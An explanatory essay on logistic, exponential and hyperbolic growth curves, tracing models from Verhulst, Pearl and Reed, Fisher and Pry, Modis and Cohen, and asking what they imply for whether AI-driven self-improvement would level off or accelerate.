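# Logistic or explosive growth: how a technology that changes its own conditions of growth changes the shape of its curve

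## Growth curves and the feedbacks that shape them

A growth curve shows how a quantity changes over time. The quantity can be a population, the number of households with a telephone, the output of an economy or the capability of AI systems. Many technologies follow an S-curve: growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the technology runs out of new users. This picture assumes that the limit stays fixed while the technology grows towards it. That is roughly true for telephones, which do little to change the number of households.

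Other technologies alter what limits or drives their own growth. Computers help engineers design better computers. Deep wells let farmers water more land, but enough of them will drain the groundwater they all draw on. People who study growth disagree about when such a technology levels off and when it speeds up, partly because they use the word "growth" for several curves that look similar at the start.

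### Growth rate, doubling time and feedback

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time divided by its present size. A village of 1,000 people that gains 100 in a year and a city of a million that gains 100,000 both grow at 10% a year. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to become twice as large. At a constant growth rate, every doubling takes the same time, which is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or roughly seven years at 10% a year. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the growth rate is rising.

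The ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity and write as K, is the level at which growth stops under given conditions. It can change when those conditions change. For example, an island's ceiling for sheep depends on its grass, so a farmer who sows better grass raises the ceiling.

Feedback is the effect of a quantity's present size on its own later change. Under positive feedback, an increase leads to further increases, as when savings earn interest that itself earns interest. Under negative feedback, an increase triggers a response that slows or reverses it. The systems analyst Donella Meadows, in an essay on where to intervene in complex systems, gives the example of someone filling a bath who watches the water and turns off the tap when it is high enough. The labels refer only to the direction of the effect, so a harmful process such as an epidemic can also spread by positive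 feedback.

Negative feedback that arrives late can also make a quantity overshoot its target. Meadows once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the taps, so the water swung back and forth between hot and cold. If an overshoot crosses a threshold of irreversible damage, it can end in collapse.

### Three equations

Write A for the size of the growing thing, t for time and k for a constant. The expression dA/dt then stands for the amount by which A increases per unit of time. The simplest growth equation makes that increase proportional to the size:

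dA/dt = kA

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is k at every size. This is exponential growth, which positive feedback produces when each unit contributes the same amount to further growth, however many units there are.

The logistic equation adds a brake:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

The factor in brackets is the negative feedback. While A is tiny compared with K, the factor is close to 1 and barely slows growth. When A reaches K, the factor is zero and growth stops. The feedback responds to the present size without delay, so the curve rises smoothly to its ceiling without overshooting, unlike the hotel shower.

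In the third equation the increase goes up with the square of the size:

dA/dt = kA²

The growth rate is now kA, so it doubles when A doubles. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth because its graph is a hyperbola. Unlike exponential growth, it reaches infinity at a finite date, as does growth under any equation dA/dt = kAᵖ with p above 1. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular. Super-exponential growth is the broader term for any growth whose growth rate keeps rising without limit, whether or not it is singular.

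An example with numbers shows how far apart the three end up. Let all of them start at size 1 and grow at first by 10% a year, compounding continuously, and let the logistic curve have a ceiling of 100. (The constant k is 0.1 for the exponential and the hyperbola. For the logistic it is 0.101, to make up for the 1% of its ceiling that it already fills.)

| Curve | Growth rate at size A | Size at year 5 | Size at year 9 | Size at year 50 |
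|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | k | 1.65 | 2.46 | 148 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | k(1 − A/K) | 1.65 | 2.45 | 61 |
| Hyperbolic | kA | 2 | 10 | none: infinite at year 10 |

At year 9 the exponential and the logistic differ by less than 1%, because the logistic curve has reached only a fortieth of its ceiling and the ceiling has barely slowed it. By year 50 the logistic curve has passed the middle of its climb and its growth rate has dropped to about 4% a year, while the exponential, which has no ceiling, still grows at 10%.

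The hyperbola first doubles after 5 years, while the exponential takes nearly 7. The hyperbola's second doubling takes 2.5 years and its third 1.25, each half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 years, and the equation gives no values after that. At year 9, the growth rate has reached 100% a year.

A technology can therefore feed its own growth for a long time without its growth rate ever rising. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by a writer employed at OpenAI, collects historical cases of technologies that were used to produce more of themselves. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the equipment for laying more railways. The essay treats this as the normal pattern in the history of technology, which seems right. But if each tonne of iron tools helps to make a fixed amount of new iron every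 year, the stock of iron grows exponentially, as in the first equation, until ore or customers run short. The third equation would apply only if a larger stock of iron also made each tonne more productive, which does not follow from iron being used to make iron.

### How a technology acts on its own growth

Some technologies raise the ceiling on growth. Fertiliser, for example, lets the same fields feed more people, so the population can grow further before food limits it. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, place fertilisers in a long series of such changes, from tools and fire through farming to vaccines.

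Whether a rising ceiling can do more than prolong growth depends on how the logistic equation is written. In the form kA(1 − A/K), the growth rate can never exceed k, however high the ceiling K climbs, so a rising ceiling can at most keep growth close to exponential. Johansen and Sornette instead write the equation as rA(K − A). The two forms trace the same curve when the ceiling is fixed, with k equal to rK, but when the ceiling moves, a higher K also raises the growth rate in the second form. This is how Johansen and Sornette get from a rising ceiling to singular growth. Choosing the second form therefore means claiming that better conditions make things grow faster as well as further.

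A technology may also raise its own growth rate directly, even if the ceiling on its growth stays fixed. Programmers use software to write software, so if better tools let the same programmers improve software faster, the growth rate of software quality rises along with the quality.

Or it can shorten the loop. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several ways in which AI could help to build better AI, and one of them is to make the training of the next model more efficient, so that the model arrives sooner. It can then start work on its own successor sooner as well. The individual steps need not get any larger for the curve to steepen, because they come more often. (Ord calls the time that one trip round the loop takes the generation time.)

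The remaining effects work against the technology. It may deplete its surroundings, as when better nets let a fishing fleet catch more until few fish are left to breed. It may also cause its surroundings to become resistant to it. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and spare resistant ones, so heavy use breeds resistant strains and makes the drug less effective. Antibiotics also appear on Johansen and Sornette's list of things that raised the ceiling for human population, so one technology can affect its own growth in several ways at once, and in opposite directions.

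When a technology changes its own conditions of growth, the shape of the curve can depend on which effect comes to dominate first. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a model by Rein Taagepera that couples population, technology and non-renewable resources. Technology speeds up population growth, a larger population speeds up technology, and both use up resources. Growth starts out hyperbolic, and the same equations then allow three outcomes. If resources run short first, the population levels off and will probably decline afterwards. If societies learn to recycle before resources run short, hyperbolic growth goes on for longer. If the population becomes very large while resources still last, growth turns doubly exponential, which is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity at a finite date.

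### What the infinite date means

People can use a singular equation without believing that anything will become infinite. Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings of "technological singularity", one of which is infinite progress in finite time, and remarks that few people, if any, find that one plausible. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it. The equation must fail by the date at which it gives an infinite value, because something it leaves out will have become dominant. Johansen and Sornette interpret such dates as signs of an approaching change of regime. Sandberg points to the singularities in the equations of gravity, which physicists treat as limits of the theory while still using it everywhere else.

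Sandberg quotes one group of growth theorists who set two conditions for any plausible account of knowledge growth: knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, and it must not have started from zero at a finite date in the past. The first condition rules out every exponent above 1 and the second rules out every exponent below 1, leaving only exact exponential growth. Sandberg objects that these conditions require a simplified model to hold for all time, which is unnecessary.

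The objection looks sound, and a further reason to accept it is that exponential growth in anything that takes up space or material cannot go on for ever either. Sandberg notes that even if a civilisation expanded into space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, which every exponential eventually overtakes. Since both exponential and hyperbolic growth must end, this limit does not help decide between them. It is more useful to ask how far a curve gets before it bends.

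Hyperbolic growth can still be abrupt when it has a ceiling. Adding the limiting factor from the logistic equation gives dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K). With the same ceiling of 100 and initial growth of 10% a year, the curve stays finite and levels off like any S-curve, but it passes 50 shortly after year 10 and 99 before year 11. The ordinary logistic curve takes about 45 years to reach 50 and about 91 to reach 99. People who expect growth to level off and people who expect it to become explosive (here meaning that it follows a singular curve for most of the way) could therefore both be right about the same technology. Ord makes the general point that a hyperbola may stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level.

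Under this defence, however, a singular equation gives only the latest possible date for its own failure. The real process may leave the curve long before then, and the equation doesn't show when.

### Why the question matters for AI

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far better than every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

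Good described a positive feedback loop and more or less assumed the shape of its growth curve. In an earlier version of the argument, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that at this point an explosion "will clearly occur". But the loop alone does not make an explosion certain. Each improvement might be harder to make than the last, or might require just as long a wait for new chips and experiments. The loop could then run for many rounds while growth stayed steady or faded.

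A partial version of the loop already exists. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the research organisation METR concluded in November 2026 that AI accounted for most of a recent acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic, although human researchers remained in control of the work. This is evidence of positive feedback, but it doesn't show whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic, since both involve positive feedback. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reviews the arguments on both sides and reduces the dispute to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

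## Growth towards a fixed limit

The logistic curve works best where growth has an external limit and each step of growth uses up some of the remaining room. For example, the number of households limits how many can get a first telephone, and each household that gets one reduces the number still without.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst first worked this out for human populations. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, translates the central passages of his 1845 memoir. Verhulst began with a country that has land to spare. If 1,000 people there become 2,000 in 25 years, he saw no reason why the 2,000 should not become 4,000 in the next 25. The United States was his example, since its population had multiplied by about 2.1 every 25 years between 1790 and 1840. Once settlers have taken the good land, however, growth must slow. Verhulst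 supposed that the growth rate then falls in proportion to the population added, which leads to

growth rate = m − nA

where A is the population and m and n are constants. This is the logistic equation, with k = m and the ceiling K = m/n. Verhulst admitted that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about how the growth rate declines, and he chose this one because it was the simplest. The shortage of land gives a reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't give the exact shape of the approach.

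The British statistician Udny Yule, whose 1925 address Shulman also excerpts, drew a useful test from the equation. In logistic growth, the growth rate falls from the start, even while the yearly additions are still getting larger. If the growth rate rises steadily, temporary disturbances aside, the growth cannot be following a single logistic curve. In *Focusing on the Growth Rate of Technological Adoption*, Wheeler (1986) criticizes models of consumer durables for concentrating on the level of adoption when the growth rate is the more sensitive measure.

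### One product replacing another

A forecaster studying how a new product replaces an old one doesn't need to estimate the ceiling, because no product can have more than 100% of a market. Fisher and Pry (1971) based a method on this in *A simple substitution model of technological change*.

Let f be the new product's share of the market, so that 1 − f is the share of the old one. The new product gains ground faster when more people already use it, since it is then better known and usually cheaper. It also gains faster when more people still use the old product, since only they can switch. The simplest equation with both effects is

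df/dt = cf(1 − f)

where c is a constant. This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. Now divide the new share by the old one. The ratio f/(1 − f) grows exponentially at the constant rate c, all the way from the first customers to the last. Its logarithm therefore rises along a straight line:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = c(t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the date when the two shares are equal. A forecaster can plot the first few years on this scale, draw a straight line through the points and read off the rest of the substitution.

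One of the historical cases was the switch from soap to synthetic detergents in the United States. Detergents took nearly nine years to go from 10% to 90% of the market, and they reached half of it in about 1951. Over those years the ratio of detergent to soap rose from 1:9 to 9:1, or 81-fold, which makes c about 0.5 a year. The fitted line then gives these values:

| Year | Log of the ratio | Detergent for each unit of soap | Detergent's share |
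|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 1949 | −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 1951 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1953 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1955 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |

The share column follows an S-curve, while the logarithm rises by the same amount every two years. Fisher and Pry report that their model fits a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

But the method forecasts shares, and a share can level off while the amount used keeps growing. Electric lamps could never provide more than 100% of artificial light, but cheap electric light led people to use far more light than they had bought from gas companies.

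First purchases of a new kind of product follow a similar course, with people who don't yet own one in the place of the old product. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known model of this in 1969. In his model some people buy on their own initiative, at a constant rate a, and others imitate earlier buyers, at a rate that rises with the share F of eventual buyers who already own the product:

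dF/dt = (a + bF)(1 − F)

If a is zero, this is Fisher and Pry's equation. If a is positive, adoption can start without any existing users, and sales peak a little before half the eventual buyers have bought. The factor 1 − F slows adoption because the model counts only first purchases and holds the number of eventual buyers fixed.

### Growth in competition

The physicist Cesare Marchetti, who worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, applied logistic curves well beyond consumer markets. In the 1970s he and his colleagues treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as competitors in a single energy market, and extended Fisher and Pry's model to more than two competitors. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* adds an economic basis and, as an example, forecasts the market penetration of nuclear energy from an assessment of its economics. Nuclear power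 did not follow Fisher and Pry's model, in which a substitution never reverses. Its share of the world's electricity reached about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen below 10%.

Marchetti came to see logistic growth as the general pattern of growth in competition, and the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis has made the most ambitious case for it. The argument, taken from ecology, is that wherever things multiply, compete for a limited resource and undergo selection, they will eventually crowd one another and growth will level off. This is the best general reason to expect every growth curve to level off, because it applies even when nobody can yet say what the scarce resource will be. But because the argument is so general, it can't be used to predict when growth will slow.

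Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to estimate the date from history. He collected 13 lists of turning points from sources including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and grouped their 302 dates into 28 "canonical milestones" from the Big Bang to the Internet. Nobody can directly measure how much complexity each milestone added, so he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all the milestones were about equally important. On that assumption, a milestone followed by another after 50 years adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100 years.

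Because the milestones crowd together towards the present, complexity in this sense rises steeply. Modis fitted two curves to it. The logistic fitted somewhat better than the exponential (he gives confidence levels of 70% and 30%). It put the peak rate of change around 1990 and the next milestones at about 2038, 2083 and 2152. On the exponential, the next three milestones would follow at intervals of 13, 6 and 3 years, and all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. Modis's exponential is a function of the milestone number, not of calendar time. In calendar time each gap is about half the one before, as with the doublings of a hyperbola, so the growth would be singular. Modis counted this absurd result as a second reason to prefer the logistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same 28 milestones in his book *The Singularity Is Near* to argue that a technological singularity is approaching.

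The choice of milestones matters most at the recent end, where the two curves diverge. Modis had started with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session, but critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for independent lists. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought its calendar format distorted the dates there, so he added a list of his own. The estimated peak therefore depends heavily on Modis's own judgment of which twentieth-century events mattered.

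Culpepper (2015), in the opinion piece *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, finds the milestones plausible but objects that Modis never justifies the limit. In Verhulst's equation, the limit represents food, water and space, but it is unclear what would limit ideas. Sandberg suggests that knowledge could grow logistically if the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts and new ones get harder to find as the stock runs down. He adds that an upper limit is less obvious for knowledge than for resources, and that the known physical limits on storing information are very high.

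Modis answers that too much complexity is self-defeating. He compares history to cream stirred into coffee, which forms a simple pattern before the stirring, an intricate one halfway through and a simple one again once everything has mixed. But the cup is a closed system, and Modis acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is an open one. The analogy gives no way to tell how far along this process an open system is.

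### What Modis has said since

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), which grew out of a 2021 talk, looks back on the forecast. Exponential growth would have brought five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, but Modis had seen none and expected the next in about 2033. This is evidence against the exponential if one accepts his judgement of what counts as a milestone.

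The emergence of AI then didn't fit the logistic timetable either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (Modis, 2023) treats AI as the latest milestone and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the Internet milestone of 1995. The logistic had predicted a gap of 38 years, and the exponential 13.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the analysis around 14 human milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He asked more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions, but only a few scientists contributed. He also included 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he checked. He notes that everything before the Renaissance follows an exponential trend and hardly affects where the peak falls, which leaves five gaps between milestones to determine it. These gaps are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, based on the dates in *The Rise and Possible Decline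 of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026). The fit is close, but five numbers are few for locating a peak, especially when each depends on how one groups and dates events.

The estimated peak has also moved. In the 2002 fit it fell just before the Internet milestone, and in the 2026 fit it falls about 70% of the way from the Internet to AI. Converting this to a date as Modis did in 2002 gives about 2015, so the peak has moved about 25 years later in the 24 years between the fits. Repeatedly fitting a logistic to growth that had not yet begun to slow could produce the same shift. It could also be that the first estimate was a little early and the peak is now here. Modis writes that the rise of novelty "may soon begin slowing".

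AI's place on the curve is unsettled. In 2023 Modis expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, but in 2026 he expected it to add more. By his definition, AI adds more complexity the sooner the next milestone follows it. If that milestone comes in 2052, as he forecast in 2023, the gap will be 29 years and AI will rank just below the Internet, while a gap of 27 years, ending in 2050, would put AI just above. A milestone well before 2050 would be strong evidence against the whole curve.

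### Pearl and Reed's ceiling

The biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, at Johns Hopkins University, made the most famous logistic forecast, and it took decades to find out what was wrong with it. They arrived at Verhulst's equation independently and, in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (1920), fitted it to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. They reasoned that a population in an "area of fixed limits" grows in proportion to its size and to the means of support it has not yet used. Their curve levelled off at 197 million people.

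The logistic curve forecast well at first. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) report in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* that it missed the 1920 census by 1.6% and the 1930 census by a quarter of one per cent. In 1940 it was 3.7% too high. They did not know whether this was a passing fluctuation, so they fitted a second curve that included the new counts. Its ceiling was lower, at 184 million. They hoped to say in 1950 which curve forecast better.

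Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* gives the later census counts, which the table compares with both curves (all figures in millions).

| Year | Curve of 1920 | Curve of 1940 | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

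By 1970 the population had passed both ceilings. The downward revision of 1940 had moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

Yule's test would have shown a problem with the curve earlier than the population totals did. In 1950 the population was less than 2% above the 1920 curve, a smaller error than in 1940. But it had grown by 7% in the 1930s and 15% in the 1940s, while the curve predicted that growth would slow from 11% to 9%. In the 1950s growth reached 18%. A growth rate that rises for two decades in a row is hard to reconcile with a single logistic curve, even if the curve fits the totals well.

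Pearl and Reed's 197 million also came from a different kind of calculation than Fisher and Pry's 100%. Their curve passes exactly through the census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910. Suppose that the ceiling is 197.27 million, and divide the population in each of those years by the room still left below the ceiling. The results are 0.020, 0.133 and 0.873, and each is 6.56 times the one before. On Fisher and Pry's logarithmic scale the three points form a straight line, and with any other ceiling they would not. So the ceiling was simply the number that made three censuses line up. It didn't come from any survey of land, harvests or the number of children that families wanted. (The last of the three censuses also came just before the midpoint of the curve, and early data are a poor guide to a ceiling.)

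Pearl and Reed had made one reservation. A population would stay on its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" changed the conditions of its growth, and they counted economic and social conditions among these. The reservation was fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any failure can be blamed on changed conditions. The conditions did change, though without a cataclysm on American soil. Families had more children after the Second World War, and farmers got much more food from each acre, so the United States could support more people on nearly the same area. When Texas A&M University fitted a logistic to the counts up to 2000, the ceiling was 442.5 million, more than twice the ceiling estimated in 1920.

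A logistic forecast is therefore trustworthy only if the limit does not depend on the thing that grows. One can check this by trying to state the limit without looking at the growth curve. This works for detergents, whose market share cannot exceed 100% however fast they spread, and for first telephones, where one can at least count the households. It does not work for a population, because people change how many of them can live in the same area by clearing land, breeding better crops and building cities. Modis's milestones include writing, the printing press and the scientific method, each of which made further discoveries easier, so he needs a separate argument that the total they could lead to was fixed from the start.

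## When growth raises its own ceiling

When a population raises its own ceiling, the shape of its growth curve depends on how much each new member raises the ceiling, and on whether a higher ceiling makes the population grow faster or only for longer.

### A long trend made of S-curves

The smallest change to the logistic equation is to let the ceiling K vary over time. In *Carrying capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) let it rise to a higher level along its own S-curve, because people must first invent a technology that lifts the limit, and the technology must then spread. They applied the model to the populations of England and Japan and reported that two pulses of growth, with a single change of limit, appeared to confirm it in both countries.

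Whether two pulses are visible in a curve depends on when the ceiling rises. Suppose a population starts at 1 under a ceiling of 100, with k at 10% a year, and the ceiling then jumps to 1,000. (A jump is simpler to calculate than an S-shaped rise and shows the same effect.) If the jump comes in year 100, the population has reached more than 99% of the old ceiling and has almost stopped growing. The jump raises its growth rate from 0.05% to 9% a year, and 22 years later the population reaches half of the new ceiling. The graph shows two S-curves with a plateau between them.

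If the jump comes in year 30 instead, when the population is only 17, there is no plateau. The population reaches 500 in year 71, just two years later than if the ceiling had always been 1,000. Nobody could tell from the population figures that the ceiling had ever been lower. According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska, 2025), Pearl and Reed suggested that a human population may move from one logistic curve to the next well before the first levels off, and so pass through several ceilings without a visible pause.

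A long trend can therefore consist of successive S-curves, each of which would have levelled off on its own. A prediction that a particular technology will soon reach its limit contradicts an extrapolation of the long trend only if it is combined with the claim that no new technology will take over.

The series as a whole can accelerate for a while. Suppose each ceiling is ten times as high as the last. If a new one arrives every 100 years, the population grows by an average of 2.3% a year. The average rises to 4.6% if a new ceiling arrives every 50 years, and to 9.2% if one arrives every 25. These figures could be mistaken for the early part of a hyperbola. But a population that grows by at most 10% a year needs 23 years to become ten times as large, so once the ceilings arrive faster than that, it can't keep up and just grows at 10% a year.

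### Cohen's model

Meyer and Ausubel's ceiling follows the calendar. It would rise on the same dates if the population were half as large, so the population has no influence on its own limit. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen closed the loop in an article in *Science* in 1995. DASIL, a data-analysis lab at Grinnell College, offers students a calculator based on his two equations. With A for the population, they are

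dA/dt = rA(K − A)

dK/dt = c · dA/dt

The upper equation is the logistic in the form that Johansen and Sornette also use. Its growth rate is r times the room left under the ceiling, K − A. In the lower equation, each additional person raises the ceiling by c. Cohen called c the Condorcet parameter, after the Enlightenment philosopher who expected the human mind to remove every obstacle to progress.

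The behaviour of the model follows from counting places. Each newcomer takes up one place and creates c new ones, so the room left changes by c − 1. If A₀ and K₀ are the population and the ceiling at the start, then

K − A = (K₀ − A₀) + (c − 1)(A − A₀)

If c is below 1, the room shrinks with every newcomer and reaches zero when the population is A₀ + (K₀ − A₀)/(1 − c). Substituting the expression for the room into Cohen's upper equation gives an ordinary logistic curve with this higher ceiling. If c is 1, every newcomer creates as much room as they take up. The room stays constant, so the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.

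If c is above 1, the room expands as the population grows. Once the population is large, it grows at a rate close to r(c − 1)A². This is the hyperbolic equation, so growth is singular. The table shows a population that starts at 1 under a ceiling of 100 and at first grows by 10% a year.

| Places created by each newcomer (c) | Size at year 50 | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | levels off at 100 |
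| 0.5 | 86 | levels off at 199 |
| 0.9 | 130 | levels off at 991 |
| 1 | 148 | exponential, 10% a year |
| 1.1 | 173 | infinite at year 69 |
| 1.5 | 535 | infinite at year 53 |
| 2 | none | infinite at year 46 |

A value only slightly above 1 is enough for the equations to reach infinity. At 1.01 they do so in year 92. Johansen and Sornette derived singular growth from a stronger assumption, that the ceiling rises as a power δ of the population, with δ above 1. This gives a growth exponent p of 1 + δ, which is more than 2. Cohen's model produces singular growth even when the ceiling stays in a fixed proportion to the population, as long as that proportion is above 1.

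Increasing returns could make c larger than 1. DASIL gives the example of doctors who cure diseases better when more of them work together, so that each additional doctor also makes the others more useful. Without increasing returns, DASIL considers a value between 0 and 1 the most realistic for human populations, because one more person will probably raise the ceiling, but by no more than one place. This is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement, and it averages over very different people, since a single plant breeder may create room for millions.

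### Returns that diminish with size

The first few cooperating villages probably gain more from one another than the millionth does. Cohen therefore also proposed a variant in which c falls as the population grows:

c = L/A

L is a constant. When the population is a tenth of L, each newcomer creates ten places, and when it is twice L, each creates half a place. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* (Stutz, 2014) describes L as the population size beyond which another brain or pair of hands no longer brings economies of scale.

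With this c, the ceiling rises with the logarithm of the population:

K = K₀ + L ln(A/A₀)

Each doubling of the population thus raises the ceiling by the same amount, 0.69 times L. While the population is below L, each additional person raises the ceiling by more than one place, so the room for growth increases and the growth rate rises. Above L, each additional person adds less than one place, and the growth rate falls.

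The acceleration can be large. If the population starts at 1 under a ceiling of 1.1, with L at 10, it has only 0.1 of room to grow. By the time the population reaches 10, the ceiling is at about 24 and the room has grown to 14, so the growth rate is 141 times its initial value. A rate that began at 0.01% a year would now be 1.4%. After that, the growth rate declines and the population levels off at about 37. With no outside event, the same two equations produce a very long period of near-stagnation, then an explosion (growth that is super-exponential for a time, without becoming singular), and then a plateau.

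The growth rate peaks when the population reaches L, and in the example the population then grows to almost four times L before it stops. The suggestion in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) that L could represent the maximum possible population therefore doesn't follow from the equations.

### Room that arrives late

In Cohen's model, newcomers raise the ceiling at once. But an orchard takes years to bear fruit, and soil that farmers exhaust may also take years to fail. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, built this delay into the ceiling. They returned to the standard logistic form, kA(1 − A/K), and assumed, in suitably scaled units, that

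K(t) = a + bA(t − τ)

The constant a is the part of the ceiling that nature provides. The rest depends on the population's size one delay τ earlier, and b is the number of places each member creates. The constant b has nearly the same role as Cohen's c.

Growth stops when the population equals its ceiling. Setting A = a + bA gives the level at which this happens:

A = a/(1 − b)

If nature provides room for 1 and b is 0.5, the population stops at 2. If b is 0.9, it stops at 10. These totals can also be found by adding up successive rounds. With b at 0.9, the first unit of population creates room for 0.9 more, which creates room for 0.81, then 0.73, and so on, and the series adds up to 10. The total is very sensitive to b when b is close to 1. Raising b from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20.

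When the delay is long, the population goes through these rounds one at a time. In each round it grows along an S-curve to the current limit, then levels off until the effect of that growth raises the limit again. Starting at 1 with b at 0.5, it climbs to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.88, in ever smaller steps towards 2. With b at 2, it climbs to 3, 7, 15 and 31, and the steps never end. The population's own growth produces all these steps, whereas Meyer and Ausubel had to put in the change of limit from outside. Yukalov and colleagues point out that earlier variants of the logistic equation gave either a single S-curve or oscillations around a constant level.

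They find that growth has no limit when b is 1 or more. It is linear when b is exactly 1, because each step adds the same amount, and exponential on average when b is greater than 1. It never reaches infinity in a finite time, even if each member of the population creates room for twenty more.

### Growth that destroys its own basis

When b is negative, the population destroys room instead of creating it, as when people cut down forests faster than they regrow. If each member destroys less than one place, the population swings above and below its final level, by less each time, and settles below the natural ceiling. With b at −0.5, it settles at two thirds of that ceiling.

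If each member destroys more than one place, the outcome depends on how soon the damage appears. Suppose that b is −2 and that the population would grow by 10% a year with unlimited room. Yukalov and colleagues' formula then gives a critical delay of about 12 years. If the damage appears sooner, the swings die down and the population settles at a third of the natural ceiling. If it appears later, each swing is larger than the one before, as in Meadows's hotel shower, until the ceiling drops to zero and the population dies out at a finite date. The destruction per head is the same in both cases, but with the longer delay the population has already grown far beyond what the damaged environment can support by the time the damage appears.

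This model still has a natural ceiling that renews itself. A population that lives on a stock that doesn't renew has no lasting level. In Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska's example of yeast or bacteria in a sealed container with a fixed amount of sugar, the plateau is short, and the population declines when the sugar runs out. Anyone who stopped observing during the plateau would have recorded a logistic curve.

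Well-documented human cases are hard to find. Easter Island used to be the standard example of a society that destroyed the resources it depended on, and its population figures do roughly follow a Verhulst-type curve. But an outside catastrophe can produce a similar curve, and Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska note that recent research puts much more weight on contact with Europeans, including raiders who enslaved islanders and took them to South America.

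A population can also raise its ceiling by needing less per member. When rising seas cut off a group of mammoths on an island off the west coast of North America, their descendants evolved to about a tenth of the weight of their mainland ancestors, so the same plants could feed more of them. A technology that saves fuel or land likewise raises the ceiling for humans without adding resources.

### Why the same rising ceiling gives different curves

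In Cohen's model with c = 2, and in Yukalov and colleagues' model with b = 2 and almost no delay, each new member raises the ceiling by two, so the ceiling is about twice the population once the population is large. Yet the population in Cohen's model reaches infinity at a finite date, while the population in Yukalov and colleagues' model grows exponentially forever.

The two models use different forms of the logistic equation, and only in Cohen's can a higher ceiling raise the growth rate without limit. In the standard form, the growth rate depends on the fraction of places that are still free, so it can't exceed k. It stays at half of k if the ceiling is always twice the population, and at 90% of k if the ceiling is always ten times the population. In Cohen's form, the growth rate depends on the number of free places. With the ceiling at twice the population, it equals rA, which doubles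 whenever the population doubles.

Which form is right depends on what holds growth back. In a town where each roof fitted with solar panels helps to sell the next, the installers may already be working as fast as they can. Twice as many empty roofs would then keep them busy for longer but wouldn't make any of them faster, so the standard form applies. If they instead spend most of their time looking for willing owners, twice as many willing owners in the same town would halve the time each installer takes to find the next job, so Cohen's form applies. But it can hold only up to a point, because even an installer who never has to look for a customer needs a day or two for each roof.

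Human populations also have such a limit, however much room they have to grow. Stutz puts their highest natural rate of increase somewhere between 1% and 10% a year, given the length of pregnancy, breastfeeding and childhood. Cohen's equation has no such limit, so its singular case can describe a human population only while the growth rate is below the biological maximum.

A rising ceiling can therefore produce hyperbolic growth for a long time and exponential growth afterwards. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) analyses models in which the ceiling grows at a rate proportional to the population, while the population follows a logistic equation with a fixed maximum rate. At first the ceiling rises slowly and the population stays close beneath it, so both grow at the same rate. That rate doubles each time the population doubles, which makes the curve hyperbolic. Later the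 ceiling rises faster than the population can multiply, and the population grows exponentially at its maximum rate, however far the ceiling pulls ahead. If the maximum is 3% a year and growth starts at 0.1%, the growth rate can double several times before the maximum has a noticeable effect. A long record of accelerating growth is thus compatible with both forms of the equation.

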